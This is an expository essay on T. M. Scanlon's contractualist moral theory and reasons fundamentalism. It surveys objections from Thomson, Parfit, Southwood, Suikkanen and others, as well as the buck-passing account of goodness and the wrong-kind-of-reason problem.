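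Prichard thought that no further question arises. In his view, when you see that you borrowed the money and promised to return it, you immediately see that you ought to return it, and that settles what to do. In his best-known article, from 1912, he asks whether moral philosophy rests on a mistake. Hieronymi takes the mistake to be looking for some further reason to do one's duty. In his 2025 draft, Scanlon says it is thinking that we need an argument to get from the facts of a situation to a conclusion about what we ought to do.

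Prichard's dilemma shows why it is hard to tell you more. I could say that your friend may remember the loan one day and never lend you anything again, but that reason would disappear if he lost his memory for good. Or I could say that you should pay because it would be wrong not to, but that would not help if you suspect that "wrong" is only a word you learned to fear as a child. Hieronymi notes that several prominent philosophers have had such suspicions, including Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Bernard Williams. Nietzsche and Plato's Thrasymachus had darker theories about whose interests morality serves.

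Hieronymi explains that Scanlon is looking for an answer between the horns of the dilemma. He wants to understand better what reason an act's wrongness itself gives us, not to find a further reason against the act. We can usually do this for other kinds of requirement. You should floss because you will otherwise get gum disease, and requirements of prudence matter because your own well-being matters. Rules of grammar matter because we want to communicate. But when philosophers try to say why avoiding wrong acts is so important, their answers vary wildly. Some say that we would otherwise disobey God, others that we would spoil the harmony of our souls, contradict ourselves, or bring about less happiness than we could have.

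Scanlon thinks these answers leave out something he noticed when he read Singer's article on famine. Besides thinking about how much good he could do, he had the distinct thought that it would be wrong not to help.

### Living on terms that others can accept

Scanlon's own answer is that we have good reason to want to live with other people on terms that we can justify to each of them. Your friend could reasonably reject a principle that lets borrowers keep whatever lenders forget, so if you kept his money, you could not justify it to him. This is true even though he has forgotten the loan and will never ask you to justify yourself. He will go on liking you whatever you do, so your reason to repay him cannot be that you want his good opinion, but you do have reason to want to deserve it.

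Hieronymi explains the appeal of this idea by comparing morality with self-government. We imagine ourselves as both legislators who choose the principles and citizens who have to live under them, all with equal standing. Suppose you stamp on somebody's foot for fun. His dentist also hurts him, but acts on a principle that he could not reasonably reject, whereas he could reasonably reject one that lets people hurt him for their amusement. You neglect his interest in avoiding pain, and you also deny him his say in how people may treat one another. Hieronymi calls this a failure to accord him a certain form of respect. You can fail in this way without feeling contempt for him, simply by violating principles that people would follow if they respected each other in this way.

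The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this respect with the human capacity to assess reasons. If people's distinctive feature is their ability to judge whether a justification is good enough, then the way to value a person is to treat her according to principles she could not reasonably reject.

Scanlon does not claim to have proved that we should care about living under principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and he thinks utilitarians are in the same position. Mill tried to prove utilitarianism by arguing that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to everyone taken together. Critics often object that other people's happiness need not benefit me. Scanlon suggests a more charitable reading, in which a person's good includes everything she has reason to want, such as an end to a distant famine, even if she gains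 nothing from it. Mill could then be claiming that we all have strong reason to care about the general happiness, and so to live in what he called "unity with our fellow creatures". Scanlon makes the same kind of claim for living under such principles. He doubts that maximising the sum of happiness, regardless of who gets it, is a better way of being in unity with people.

### Can we go any deeper?

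Nicholas Southwood thinks this answer is not fundamental enough. Scanlon starts from the claim that we have reason to want a certain relation with others, and Southwood wants to know what that claim rests on. Bocchiola (2015) describes Southwood's alternative as a third form of contractualism, besides the Hobbesian kind, which begins with self-interest, and the Kantian kind, which begins with an impartial and already moral point of view. Southwood bases morality on what we would agree to if we deliberated together as well as possible. If we can say, without using moral ideas, what makes people good at deliberating, we might be able to derive morality from something outside it.

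Scanlon replies that he doesn't see how to go deeper. Even if Southwood is right that perfect deliberators would agree to repay their debts, you could ask why you should care what they would agree to. A natural answer is that reasoning with people is a good way to relate to them, which is very close to what Scanlon already says. He makes the same reply to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who also appeals to deliberation between people, and to Kant. Kant tried to derive morality from the conditions of rational agency, but Scanlon thinks people are attracted to Kant by his picture of a community whose members treat one another as ends in themselves. Scanlon calls claims about reasons "the bedrock" on which we must stand, then wonders whether he should have called them "the shifting sand".

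Hieronymi also objects that deriving morality from rationality would not explain why you wrong your friend by keeping the money. If Kant could prove that you would be contradicting yourself by keeping it, he would have shown that you had made a serious mistake. But people also make mistakes in their logic homework, and they do not owe it to their friends to get it right. Divine command theories have the same difficulty. If God forbids false testimony, I offend God by lying about you, but it is not clear why disobeying God also wrongs you. You and I could both reject, on grounds of liberty, a principle that everyone must obey God's commands.

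Many of Scanlon's critics like his account of why wrongdoing is important and would be glad to add it to their own theories. Hieronymi argues that they can do this only if they show that people could not reasonably reject their standard as a basis for living together. Most standards of excellence, piety and good reasoning fail this test. She thinks a standard of respect for persons might pass, though she is not sure it would then differ from Scanlon's. She also thinks these critics would lose something even if they succeeded, because Scanlon's principles have to be acceptable to people with very different ideals and so leave people as free as possible to live by their own consciences.

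None of this will move someone who doesn't care about justifying himself to others. In 1982, Scanlon thought that a moral theory did not have to convince such a person. It only had to make clear to people who care about morality what reasons it gives them. After he concluded that reasons do not depend on desires, he could add that the indifferent person has these reasons too. But Scanlon cannot prove this to someone who denies it. Hieronymi accepts that there may be "flat disagreement" here but suspects that it is rare.

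Kant and Hobbes both hoped to persuade the indifferent person by argument. Hobbes would tell him that keeping his agreements will make him better off, but repaying a loan that everyone else has forgotten won't, and even where the argument works it gives him the wrong kind of reason. Scanlon's inability to persuade him therefore does little to support these rivals, though it may support scepticism. Scanlon allows that we might reject the question of why we should accept moral principles and say that wrongness is a sufficient reason in itself, or "more darkly" conclude that morality cannot be justified to everyone.

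### Is rejectability a spare wheel?

Even if we have reason to avoid acts we cannot justify to others, it doesn't follow that they are wrong because we cannot justify them. In 1990, Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote that she could not believe that what makes torturing babies for fun wrong is that rules nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. She thought instead that we would all agree to forbid such torture because it is so obviously wrong.

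Suikkanen (2005), in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*, counts seventeen philosophers who made similar objections after Scanlon's book appeared. Paletta (2014), in *The Structural Competence of Contractualism*, mentions Frances Kamm's example of brutal killing and Simon Blackburn's example of principles that lead to "vast inequalities of wealth". Paletta also sets out the dilemma behind these examples. If cruelty and inequality already count morally against an act, we can explain why it is wrong without asking what anyone could reject. If they do not, it is hard to see why they are good grounds for rejecting a principle.

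Blackburn's example is the easiest for Scanlon to answer. Nobody can reject a principle simply because it leads to inequality, since objections must be personal reasons. A poor person has to say how the inequality affects his own life, perhaps by leaving him at the mercy of his employer. Suikkanen points out that contractualists may therefore reach different conclusions from people who think inequality is bad in itself, and he infers that the theory cannot be redundant. But this doesn't follow, because Scanlon could exclude impersonal reasons and still add nothing to personal ones such as the baby's pain.

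Suikkanen has another reply for words such as "cruel", which both describe an act and condemn it. He thinks we should separate the description from the condemnation. When someone objects to a principle because it permits cruelty, the objection should rest on the severe injury or mental suffering that the word describes. We then ask whether anyone has a strong enough reason to want it permitted. Patients who want surgeons to be able to cut them open have such a reason, but a torturer does not. We condemn the act as cruel only after finding that nobody could justify the suffering. Bernard Williams, from whom Suikkanen takes the idea of such "thick" concepts, thought that we could not divide them this way without damaging our understanding of them. Suikkanen thinks Williams worried unnecessarily, but Thomson could side with Williams and say that anyone who sees what the torturer is doing has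 already seen that it is wrong.

Scanlon replied to Thomson in a footnote to his 1998 book, which Hieronymi quotes. He agrees that the baby's needless suffering and death are what make the torture wrong. He says his formula was meant to describe what it is for an act to be wrong. The suffering makes the act wrong by making it reasonable to reject any principle that permits the torture.

Hieronymi compares this with etiquette, which includes rules such as thanking your host, answering invitations promptly and chewing with your mouth closed. Perhaps breaking any of these rules upsets people's social expectations. But if you fail to thank someone who has cooked for you all day, your ingratitude matters more than the upset expectation. Similarly, all wrong acts may have in common that we cannot justify them to others, even if this is not the most important thing about a particular act. Someone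 who refrained from torturing a baby mainly because torture is wrong would strike us as monstrous, since he would be out of touch with the reasons that make it wrong.

Thomson might answer that she can see that torture is wrong without thinking about justification. Hieronymi replies that an act can be horrible without being wrong. Emergency surgery without an anaesthetic is an example. So we need to know what else is true of the horrible acts that are wrong. Paletta makes the same point with a man who sleeps with his best friend's fiancée. Critics say the disloyalty and the pain fully explain why this is wrong. But if the man could prevent a terrorist attack only by betraying his friend, the betrayal would be just as disloyal and painful, and it might well be permissible. To decide whether it is, we have to compare the friend's objection with those of the people who would die in the attack.

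This shows that no single feature of the act makes it wrong whatever the circumstances, but not that we need contractualism, since Ross would also compare the disloyalty with the lives at stake. Scanlon has a stronger argument in cases where we cannot explain why an act is wrong by looking at the act alone, as when someone secretly reads your letters and never uses what he learns. Hieronymi relies on the general effects of principles to argue that the test can change our view of what we have most reason to do. Those effects make no difference in Thomson's case, because the baby's suffering is enough to settle the matter. The test looks idle in her example because no test could tell us anything new there.

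### Does contractualism define wrongness?

Scanlon's reply to Thomson depends on the distinction between what makes an act wrong and what it is for an act to be wrong. Parfit argued that Scanlon should give up his claim about what it is for an act to be wrong. If "wrong" simply means "forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject", then Scanlon's formula means only that acts are forbidden by such principles when they are forbidden by such principles. Parfit calls this a concealed tautology, and a utilitarian could accept it without changing any moral beliefs.

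Parfit thought that Scanlon should make the more substantial claim that when principles nobody could reasonably reject forbid an act, this makes the act wrong in other senses of the word. For example, it makes the act blameworthy, and gives the person who does it reason for remorse and other people reason for indignation. This claim is informative because being blameworthy is a different property from being forbidden by such principles.

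Scanlon largely agreed. When he withdrew the claim in 2004, he said his other claims for contractualism did not depend on it. On his revised view, when an act causes harm that makes it reasonable to reject any principle permitting the act, the fact that people could reasonably reject those principles makes the act wrong in the general sense.

This changes his disagreement with Thomson. He now has to say that rejectability helps to make torture wrong, which she could not believe. But he can say this without treating rejectability and the baby's suffering as rival explanations. A car with bald tyres should not be on the road because the tyres make it dangerous. The danger is part of the explanation even though the tyres cause it, and it is also what this car has in common with a car whose brakes are failing. Parfit similarly suggests that rejectability may be a higher-level property that unifies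 the many different facts that can make acts wrong.

Whether it does unify them depends on particular cases, so the concession leaves Scanlon with more to defend than a definition would. In the 2025 draft he again describes contractualism as an account of "what it is to be right or wrong". He wants such an account to explain why we should accept moral principles. But Parfit's version would also let him explain this, as long as we have reason to care about rejectability.

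### Doesn't the harm give us reason enough?

Some critics object to Scanlon's account of our reasons. They argue that the reason not to punch people is that it hurts them, and the reason not to shoot them is that they will die. You hardly need the further reason that you could not justify the act to them.

Scanlon accepts that decent people usually respond to the pain directly and seldom think about whether their acts are wrong. But he holds that wrongness gives us a further reason, which he calls higher-order because it depends on the reasons, such as the pain, that make it reasonable to reject a principle. Philip Stratton-Lake tried to defend Scanlon by dropping the claim that wrongness gives us a further reason. On his interpretation, which Suikkanen discusses, contractualism adds no new reasons to those we already have, and only explains what makes some of them moral reasons. This avoids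 the objection, but it also removes Scanlon's answer to the question of acceptance, since that answer was supposed to explain what reason an act's wrongness gives us.

Michael Ridge argued that we do need the further reason. A man is considering whether to torture someone for fun. The victim's pain gives the victim a reason to object, but the man will not feel it, so Ridge needs to explain why he has a reason to stop. Ridge answers that the man has reason to act in ways he can justify to others, and that he cannot justify the torture to his victim. Suikkanen sympathises with this argument but raises the objection that we all seem to have some reason to reduce suffering, whoever's it is, so the pain can give the torturer a reason directly. Suikkanen replies that this reason may be surprisingly weak, since it seems rational to spend money on a film instead of giving it to a charity that prevents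 torture.

Ridge's argument is not convincing in its strong form. As Parfit notes, Scanlon himself thinks that the pain of animals gives us reason to relieve it, and we can see this without first justifying ourselves to an animal. The film does not show that the reason is weak either, because torturing someone differs from failing to pay for another person's rescue. Scanlon would say that we can justify failing to pay but not torturing, but his critics can explain the difference in other ways.

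Suikkanen's main reply is that an act can be wrong even when it does no harm. Suppose someone drives home drunk and arrives safely. Nobody was hurt, so nobody's injury can have been a reason for him not to drive. His driving is wrong because many people would be hurt if everyone were free to drive drunk, and they could reject a principle that permitted it. Suikkanen says the same about a would-be murderer who misses.

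However, the drunk driver did not know that he would get home safely, and the danger to other people was already a good reason to take a taxi. Critics can say the same about the murderer. They would find it harder to explain the forgotten loan, because your friend will not miss the money and you run no risk by keeping it. If you have a strong reason to repay him, that reason is not the harm you would do by keeping the money. Scanlon can say that your friend could reasonably reject a principle that lets you decide, once he has forgotten, that the money is yours. The secret reader of letters and the factory that adds a trivial amount of pollution to a river are similar. In these cases the wrongness of an act seems to give us a reason that its effects do not. When someone is about to throw a punch, this further reason is still there, but we don't notice it because the pain is so much more obvious.

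### Does the test assume what it should explain?

Southwood's main charge against Scanlon is more general. According to a review of Southwood's *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks Scanlon's explanation is circular. If we have to make a moral judgement to decide whether an objection is good enough, the test seems to give back the moral opinions we put into it.

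Scanlon has changed his mind about where the moral judgement comes in. Hieronymi reports that in 1998 he accepted that the idea of reasonableness has "moral content", and he allowed people to reject a principle because it was unfair. He also thought we could only assess one principle by taking others for granted. We cannot ask how much of your money you must give to the poor, for instance, without assuming that some of it is yours to give. Hieronymi thinks none of this is circular, provided we can tell whether an objection is reasonable without first deciding whether the act is wrong. She adds that thinking through a difficult case like assisted suicide in this way may change our minds about it, which could not happen if we were only consulting the opinions we started with.

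In 2025, Scanlon said that the moral content comes from what we choose to consider, not from the word "reasonable". We consider everyone's personal reasons and treat similar reasons as equally important whoever has them. He accepts that these conditions are moral.

Whether relying on such conditions is circular depends on what we are trying to explain. Someone who wants to know whether she may read her colleague's diary can appeal to her colleague's right to privacy. Her argument would be circular only if it assumed that reading the diary was wrong. Ross doesn't argue in a circle when he derives our duties from prima facie duties, although he doesn't explain the prima facie duties themselves. If contractualists rely on some moral ideas to work out which acts are wrong, their theory will be less complete, but it may still be true.

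Appealing to Grey's right to his organ does not settle the question of acceptance, because White can ask why he should accept that right. Scanlon thinks consequentialism owes much of its appeal to situations like this, where the reason for saving a life is obvious and the reason for respecting a right is not. He therefore cannot allow Grey to reject a principle on the ground that it violates his rights.

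Scanlon insists that everyone's reasons matter equally, but he does not make the same mistake. He says we should accept moral principles because doing so is an appealing way to live with other people. His argument would be circular if he appealed instead to their moral entitlement to equal consideration. He can tell White that the principle takes his reasons "just as seriously as anyone else's", and he thinks White can see the value of that without already accepting any moral theory, though White may not find it much of a consolation.

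Comparing objections is more troublesome. Philip Pettit argued that if very different principles all pass the test, they must have something in common that explains why. He suggested that they might all secure a certain level of happiness for the worst off. That would then be the real moral standard, and passing the test would only be a sign that a principle meets it. Paletta answers that there is no single standard. It is reasonable to object to a judge who favours her family in court, but not to one who favours them at home, because people have different things at stake in each place. This is a fair reply to Pettit, but we still have to judge in each case which objection is stronger, and critics suspect that we consult our moral intuitions to do so.

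Suikkanen says that we should consult different intuitions, about what each of us has reason to avoid in our own lives. We can also correct these intuitions. People who think that a duty to help the poor would ruin their lives may be imagining constant interruptions, when they could meet most of the duty by paying taxes. And if we dismiss one person's objection, we must dismiss similar objections of our own. Suikkanen adds that some considerations cancel others without outweighing them. Fun is normally a reason to give a party, but it stops being one if there has been a terrible accident next door. These methods would expose a good deal of special pleading. But two well-informed and perfectly consistent people could still disagree about how much one person's privacy matters compared with another's safety.

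Scanlon distinguishes choosing for oneself from choosing for everyone, so he cannot treat comparing Grey's objection with White's as deciding what is best for one person who might be in either position. If he could, the comparison would plainly not be a moral judgement. But the distinction does not prove that choosing for everyone requires a moral judgement. It might require only a judgement about reasons, and Scanlon leaves the question open.

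Scanlon is more definite about relevance, where he grants that moral content enters. He thinks this makes his theory circular only if contractualism cannot itself settle which interests are relevant. It can settle this for the subscribers who expected to watch the match while Jones was in agony, because it can explain why a promise to them has exceptions. But a viewer with no such promise might ask why his enjoyment should count for nothing. If Scanlon says only that we do not owe it to the viewer to consider his enjoyment, the viewer could reply, as White could about Grey's right, that this is what he wanted explained.

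## Is the notion of a reason basic to everything normative?

A contractualist's explanation of why an act is wrong ends with claims about reasons. It is wrong to keep your friend's two hundred pounds because he has sufficient reason to reject any principle that would let you. Scanlon does not define a reason in other terms, because he thinks nobody can. He also thinks we can use the notion of a reason to explain all other normative notions, such as good, ought and wrong. This view is called reasons fundamentalism.

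### What a reason is

For Scanlon, a reason is a fact that counts in favour of something. Russell's *Being Realistic About Reasons*, a review of Scanlon's 2014 book of that name, gives everyday examples. Footprints at the water's edge are a reason to believe somebody has walked along the beach, and the death of someone you love is a reason to feel sad. Scanlon describes a reason for action as a four-place relation, R(p, x, c, a), which means the fact p is a reason for person x, in circumstances c, to do a.

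Finlay (2023), in *Recent Work on Normativity*, gives the example of Tony, who has toothache. Here p is the fact that Tony's tooth aches, x is Tony, and a is going to the dentist. The circumstances c include a nearby dentist who can treat him. If we change any of these, the reason may disappear. Tony's toothache is not a reason for his neighbour to go to the dentist, or for Tony to go to the optician. If the only dentist in town is known for pulling out the wrong teeth, Tony may have no reason to visit her.

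Scanlon takes facts about reasons to be basic. For example, the fact that Tony's toothache is a reason for him to see a dentist is different from the fact that his tooth aches, which is an ordinary fact about his body. Scanlon says we cannot reduce facts about reasons to facts about the natural world, or derive them from an idea of rational agency that does not already involve reasons. Whether claims about reasons can be true, and what would make them true, is a separate problem.

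Others share Scanlon's view. *Skorupski on Spontaneity, Apriority, and Normative Truth*, a critical study, describes John Skorupski's *The Domain of Reasons* (2010) as the most ambitious defence of the "Reasons First Project", the attempt to analyse everything normative in terms of reasons.

### Passing the buck

Suppose you are looking for a holiday resort and find one that is quiet, cheap and close to a warm sea. These are all reasons to go there. If a friend then tells you that it is a good resort, do you have another reason?

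Scanlon argued in 1998 that to call something good is just to say that it has other properties that give us reasons to choose it, admire it or respond to it in some similar way. He called this the buck-passing account because the reasons come from those other properties, not from goodness itself.

In *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons*, Scanlon (2023) explains why the account attracted him. He found it implausible that all good things share a single property that is our reason for promoting them. He also found it much easier to see why anyone should care about a warm sea than about something as abstract as goodness. And he thought we have reason to respond to good things in many ways, such as by admiring, imitating or enjoying them, whereas philosophers have tended to assume that we should respond to goodness only by producing more of it.

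G. E. Moore held that to call an act right is to say that it will bring more good or less evil into the world than anything else we could do. Scanlon suspects that hedonism encouraged philosophers to think this way, because if pleasure is the only good thing, it is natural to ask how we can get more of it. If Scanlon is right about goodness, a utilitarian cannot simply point out that happiness is good and conclude that we should produce as much as possible. He can still say that we have most reason to do so, but he has to argue for that claim about reasons, just as Scanlon has to argue for his.

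The disagreement is substantive, though it may seem to be only about words. Donald Regan describes goodness as a fundamental property of "to-be-promotedness", which might mean no more than that we have reason to promote good things. But Regan also thinks that we have reason to care about other people's lives only because what happens in them can make the world better. Scanlon points out that this would explain nothing on the buck-passing account, because calling what happens to others good would just be saying that we have reason to care about it.

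Raz, like Regan, held that we have reason to do something only when there is some value in it, but his view is closer to Scanlon's. Scanlon tries to narrow the remaining gap with two examples. A brave person enters a burning house because someone is trapped inside and the risk is worth taking, not because it would be courageous. But we honour her afterwards because she was courageous, so the value of courage gives us a reason that it did not give her. Loyalty is different. A person who keeps a friend's secret to his own disadvantage may well be acting out of loyalty. His reason depends on the friendship, and he would not have it if he were merely able to benefit a stranger.

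In 1998, Scanlon's examples of reason-giving properties were all natural ones, such as being pleasant. He later corrected this, accepting that normative properties can give us reasons too. The injustice of a practice, for example, is a reason to change it. He could hardly have denied this, because he thinks an act's being wrong is itself a reason not to do it. By contrast, he thinks a resort's being good is not usually a further reason to go there, beyond the properties that make it good.

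### Good hammers and good lives

Scanlon explains "good of a kind" by what he calls a point of view, a set of considerations that we treat as possible reasons, whether or not anybody has them. When we call something a good hammer, we mean that it has the properties that people's reasons for using hammers make it sensible to want, such as the right weight and balance and a smooth handle that won't give you blisters.

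If you need to drive in some nails, your reasons for choosing a hammer are its weight and its handle. The fact that it is a good hammer gives you no further reason. But suppose you are buying a present for a friend who does carpentry. You have no nails to drive in and may know nothing about balance. In this case the hammer's goodness is itself your reason for buying it, where being good means having whatever a carpenter has reason to want in a hammer.

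This explains why "good pebble" sounds odd until someone says she needs a counterweight of a certain size. It also explains why "a good spy" can mean either a skilled spy or one who spies only for a good cause. Because the reasons are only possible ones, we can call someone a good assassin without thinking that anybody should hire him.

What is good for a person depends on a narrower point of view. You have reason to want the victims of a distant earthquake to be rescued, but that does not make their rescue good for you. Scanlon says that something is good for you if it is good from the point of view of your reasons to care about how your own life goes, which he calls life-based reasons. They are similar to the personal reasons that count in the test of reasonable rejection. A scientist who wants to cure cancer to save lives has a different kind of reason, which Scanlon calls goal-based.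 If she succeeds, her life also goes better, because we have life-based reasons to want our lives to include worthwhile achievements. Someone who succeeds in counting blades of grass does not benefit in this way, because the achievement is not worthwhile.

If an evening with friends would be good for you, your reasons to go are that you would enjoy it and that you have been lonely. Adding that it would be good for you would count those reasons twice. But a friend who cares about you may invite you because it would be good for you, and Scanlon thinks this is a good reason for her to do so. He accepts that this departs from his broad claim that facts about what is good are never themselves reasons. This does little to weaken reasons fundamentalism, because your friend's reason is still a fact about what you have reason to want.

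### Ought and wrong

The simplest way for a reasons fundamentalist to explain "ought" is to say that you ought to do what you have conclusive reason to do. Tony ought to go to the dentist if his reasons for going settle the matter once he has considered the cost, his fear of the drill and what else he could do with the afternoon.

Some philosophers object that a fact about reasons could not have this sort of authority, because a person could always acknowledge it and answer "So what?" Scanlon replies, in a passage Finlay quotes, that someone who agrees that he has a conclusive reason to do something cannot coherently ask what reason he has to do it. Tony may still not feel like going, but then he needs encouragement, not another reason. Scanlon's critics may feel that this assumes what he should be proving, but they would have to say what Tony is asking for, if it is neither a reason nor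 a motive.

On this view, moral requirements do not have a special kind of authority. If it is wrong to steal from your employer, you normally have conclusive reason not to, just as you have conclusive reason not to put your savings into an obvious fraud. The reasons differ in content. Losing your savings would only be foolish, whereas you could not justify the theft to your employer.

### Sufficient reasons and strong ones

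Scanlon thinks we first judge whether a reason is sufficient, without measuring its weight, and only then call it the stronger one, as with the working child's objection and the employer's. Russell quotes him as saying that the strength of a reason is "an essentially comparative notion", which we can understand only in relation to other particular reasons.

Suppose Tony has a ticket for a concert this afternoon. If his toothache is sufficient reason to miss it, even though he would enjoy the music, then the toothache is the stronger reason. Scanlon denies that we could work out which reason is stronger from the strength of Tony's desires. He also agrees with Raz that how much a consideration counts depends on the situation. The fact that you would enjoy something is usually a reason to do it. But if you would enjoy watching somebody suffer, your enjoyment may be no reason at all to watch,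 however intense it is.

Much of Scanlon's moral theory depends on the claim that a reason's weight can vary from one decision to another. For example, his answer about Jones and the World Cup requires the viewers' enjoyment to count in some decisions and not in others.

An obvious objection is that weight seems to explain sufficiency. If we ask why Tony's toothache is sufficient reason to miss the concert, the natural answer is that it is the stronger reason. On Scanlon's view, this only repeats what we wanted explained. But he can give a better answer by describing the case in more detail. Tony would be in too much pain to listen, the tooth will get worse if he waits, and the orchestra is playing the same programme next week. Once we know all this, it is not clear what we would learn by hearing that the toothache also weighs more, much as it is not clear what we learn about the resort by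 hearing that it is good.

The objection has more force when we compare several reasons. If the toothache is a stronger reason than the concert, and the concert is a stronger reason than a television programme, we expect the toothache to be a stronger reason than the programme. This would follow if reasons had weights. If we instead make a new judgement about sufficiency each time, nothing obviously guarantees that our judgements will be consistent in this way. Scanlon could say that they usually are, because they depend on the same facts about pain and enjoyment, and that we should not always expect them to be when the circumstances change.

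### Thomson's toasters

Judith Jarvis Thomson, who objected to Scanlon's account of why torture is wrong, also disagreed with him about what unifies the normative. In *Normativity* (2008), reasons come last in her order of explanation. As Finlay explains, she started from the fact that we evaluate many things that have no reasons. A toaster that burns the bread is a bad toaster, and it isn't doing what a toaster ought to do. Thomson called toasters a "normative kind", because what it is to be a toaster sets the standards for being a good one. Pebbles are not a normative kind, so without some special context there is nothing that a pebble ought to be like.

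Thomson distinguished evaluations, which are judgments that something is good or bad in some way, from directives, which are judgments about what something ought to do. She thought both depend on the kind of thing being judged. On her view, a toaster ought to brown the bread because it would be a defective toaster if it didn't, and a person ought to keep her word because she would be a defective human being if she didn't. A reason for you to do something is a fact that supports the proposition that you ought to do it. So your promise to repay a friend is a reason to repay him because it supports the conclusion that you would be a defective human being if you kept his money.

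This view has the advantage that "ought" means much the same whether we apply it to toasters or to people. It is less clear what makes a kind normative. Aristotle would have appealed to a thing's function, which works well for toasters, but Thomson recognised that tigers and human beings are normative kinds without being defined by a function. We might also ask what reason we have to avoid being defective. Finlay notes that Thomson could answer this the way Scanlon answers the question "So what?" If having a reason to do something just consists in the fact that we would be defective if we didn't do it, there is no further question to ask.

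Small reasons are a greater difficulty for Thomson. Your preference for cherry ice cream is a reason to order it, but ordering lemon would hardly make you a defective human being. Thomson could say that your preference lends a little weight to a mild claim about what you should order. But if "should" always has to do with defects, it is hard to see how your preference lends that claim any weight.

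Contractualists have a special reason to resist her view. To apply their test, we have to know what people have reason to reject. If we could know this only by knowing what a good human being would reject, and good human beings are just and considerate, we would need to know a lot about morality before we could apply the test.

Scanlon's *The unity of the normative* (2011) appeared in *Philosophical Studies* alongside two discussions of Thomson's book, one of which is *Judith Jarvis Thomson's Normativity*. Scanlon defends an account of what it is to be good of a kind, which he takes from Paul Ziff, who held that a good thing is one that answers to certain interests. He remarks that standards seem arbitrary unless some purpose or interest explains them. The remark is sensible in the case of toasters, which ought to brown bread only because people want toast.

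Living things are a harder case. Thomson thought that a good tiger is a healthy, flourishing one. In his 2023 paper Scanlon calls this forced, and says that by "a good tiger" we are more likely to mean a good specimen for a zoologist, or a tiger that doesn't threaten the people living nearby. But a tiger with three legs is defective even if nobody takes an interest in tigers, and Thomson's view explains this more easily than Scanlon's.

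Rowland (2016), in *Reasons as the Unity among the Varieties of Goodness*, agrees with Scanlon about reasons but not about Ziff. He argues that a good tennis player would still be good even if nobody were interested in tennis. On his account, a good tennis player is one whom anybody with reason to admire tennis players thereby has reason to admire. He reports that in 2011 Scanlon worried about accounts of this sort because one doomsday machine may be better than another, though nobody has reason to want any such machine. Rowland answers that in some possible world somebody does have reason to want one. Scanlon's idea of a point of view gives a simpler answer. We can treat the wish to destroy the world as though it were a reason, and ask which machine it would favour, without supposing that anybody anywhere has reason to want that.

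Rowland also argues that Thomson cannot explain reasons for belief. Dinosaur bones are a reason to believe that dinosaurs once existed, but the presence of the bones does not seem to be good as any kind of thing. But Thomson does not have to say that the bones are good in any way. She could say that someone who examined them and still refused to believe in dinosaurs would be defective as a thinker.

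### The demon who pays for admiration

The buck-passing account holds that to be good is to have properties that give people reasons for responses such as admiration. It faces the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. Suppose that an evil demon will give a fortune to anyone who admires him. We then have an excellent reason to admire him, so the account seems to imply, absurdly, that he is good. Scanlon discusses the same problem using a demon who threatens people with torture instead of offering them money.

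Parfit suggested that only "object-given" reasons should count, meaning reasons that come from the thing we are responding to. A firefighter's bravery gives us such a reason to admire her. The demon's money gives us a "state-given" reason, since that reason depends on the consequences of our admiring the demon. As Scanlon acknowledges, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen have shown that this distinction is only roughly right, because the demon's willingness to pay is also a fact about the demon. We still have to say which facts about a thing are relevant, and we cannot say that they are the facts that make it good, since we are trying to explain goodness.

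Scanlon's solution is to look at the interests people have in things of the relevant kind. If a demon will torture you unless you buy hammers from his firm, you have a strong reason to buy them. But that reason has nothing to do with driving in nails, so it doesn't make them good hammers, except perhaps for the purpose of appeasing the demon.

The solution also works for an example of Richard Kraut's. You may have reason to see a play because your mother wrote it, though the play is terrible. Scanlon would say that your reason doesn't come from the interests people have in going to the theatre. People may disagree about what these interests are. A conventional critic may want wit and believable characters, while an avant-garde director thinks audiences should leave feeling disturbed. They will disagree about which plays are good, but neither will think that your mother's authorship makes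 her play good.

Scanlon is less confident about what is good for a person. He considers a man who believes he ought to suffer for his sins. Scanlon does not think anyone could have a reason to suffer for this. But if the man did, it would seem to be a reason to want his life to go a certain way, and we might have to conclude that suffering would be good for him. Scanlon replies that it would be more like a reason to comply with morality than a life-based reason, because it would not be grounded in what the man's life is like for him. He admits this distinction is less clear than the one about hammers.

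The problem is worse when we call something good without having a kind of thing or a particular person in mind. Rowland's example is that it is good that the Nazis lost the war. This seems to mean more than that their defeat was good for many people. If it means that everyone has reason to be glad they lost, then a rich enough demon could make any disaster good by paying everyone to be glad about it. Scanlon cannot rule out the money as a reason by appealing to the interests people have in things of this kind, because the claim doesn't mention a kind. Skorupski thinks we can always ask what a good thing is good as, which would help if it were true. Scanlon leaves it open whether his solution extends to other forms of goodness.

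Other philosophers start from fittingness. Admiration fits a brave firefighter because she deserves it, and it does not fit the demon, however much he pays. A. C. Ewing explained goodness in roughly this way in 1947, and Scanlon acknowledges that Ewing's view was very similar to his own. If fittingness is basic, the demon is not a problem, because we can admit that his money is a reason to admire him and still deny that he is a fitting object of admiration. But we then have to explain ordinary reasons for action in terms of fittingness, and it is strange to say that a trip to the dentist "fits" Tony's toothache. We could accept both fittingness and reasons as basic notions, but Scanlon would then be wrong about what unifies the normative.

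### Does "normative" mean one thing?

"Normativity" is a recent word for an old subject. *Defining Normativity* (2025) reports that a search of an index of philosophical publications found 23 records for the word from the 1980s and 1,076 from 2010 to 2016. The paper argues that systematic ambiguities in the word have caused a lot of confusion.

Finlay explains that a norm, in one sense, is any standard that something can meet or fail to meet. Even a shopping list is normative in this sense, because we can check the contents of a trolley against it. But most philosophers who write about normativity are interested in standards that have real authority over us. Thomson illustrates the difference with an example in which you are playing chess and learn that hundreds of people will die unless you move your bishop horizontally. The rules forbid the move, but it would be silly to think that you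 ought not to make it.

How plausible reasons fundamentalism is depends on what "normative" means. If it means having real authority, it is very plausible that everything normative involves reasons, but partly because many philosophers explain this authority as the giving of reasons. If the word covers every standard, the claim is more ambitious, since it has to include chess and shopping lists. Scanlon could include them through his idea of a point of view. Given the aims of someone playing chess, there is reason not to move a bishop horizontally, but when lives are at stake you may have no reason to go on playing. On this account, though, chess and morality have fairly little in common. Kraut and Roger Crisp say that judgements about goodness of a kind are evaluative and not normative at all.

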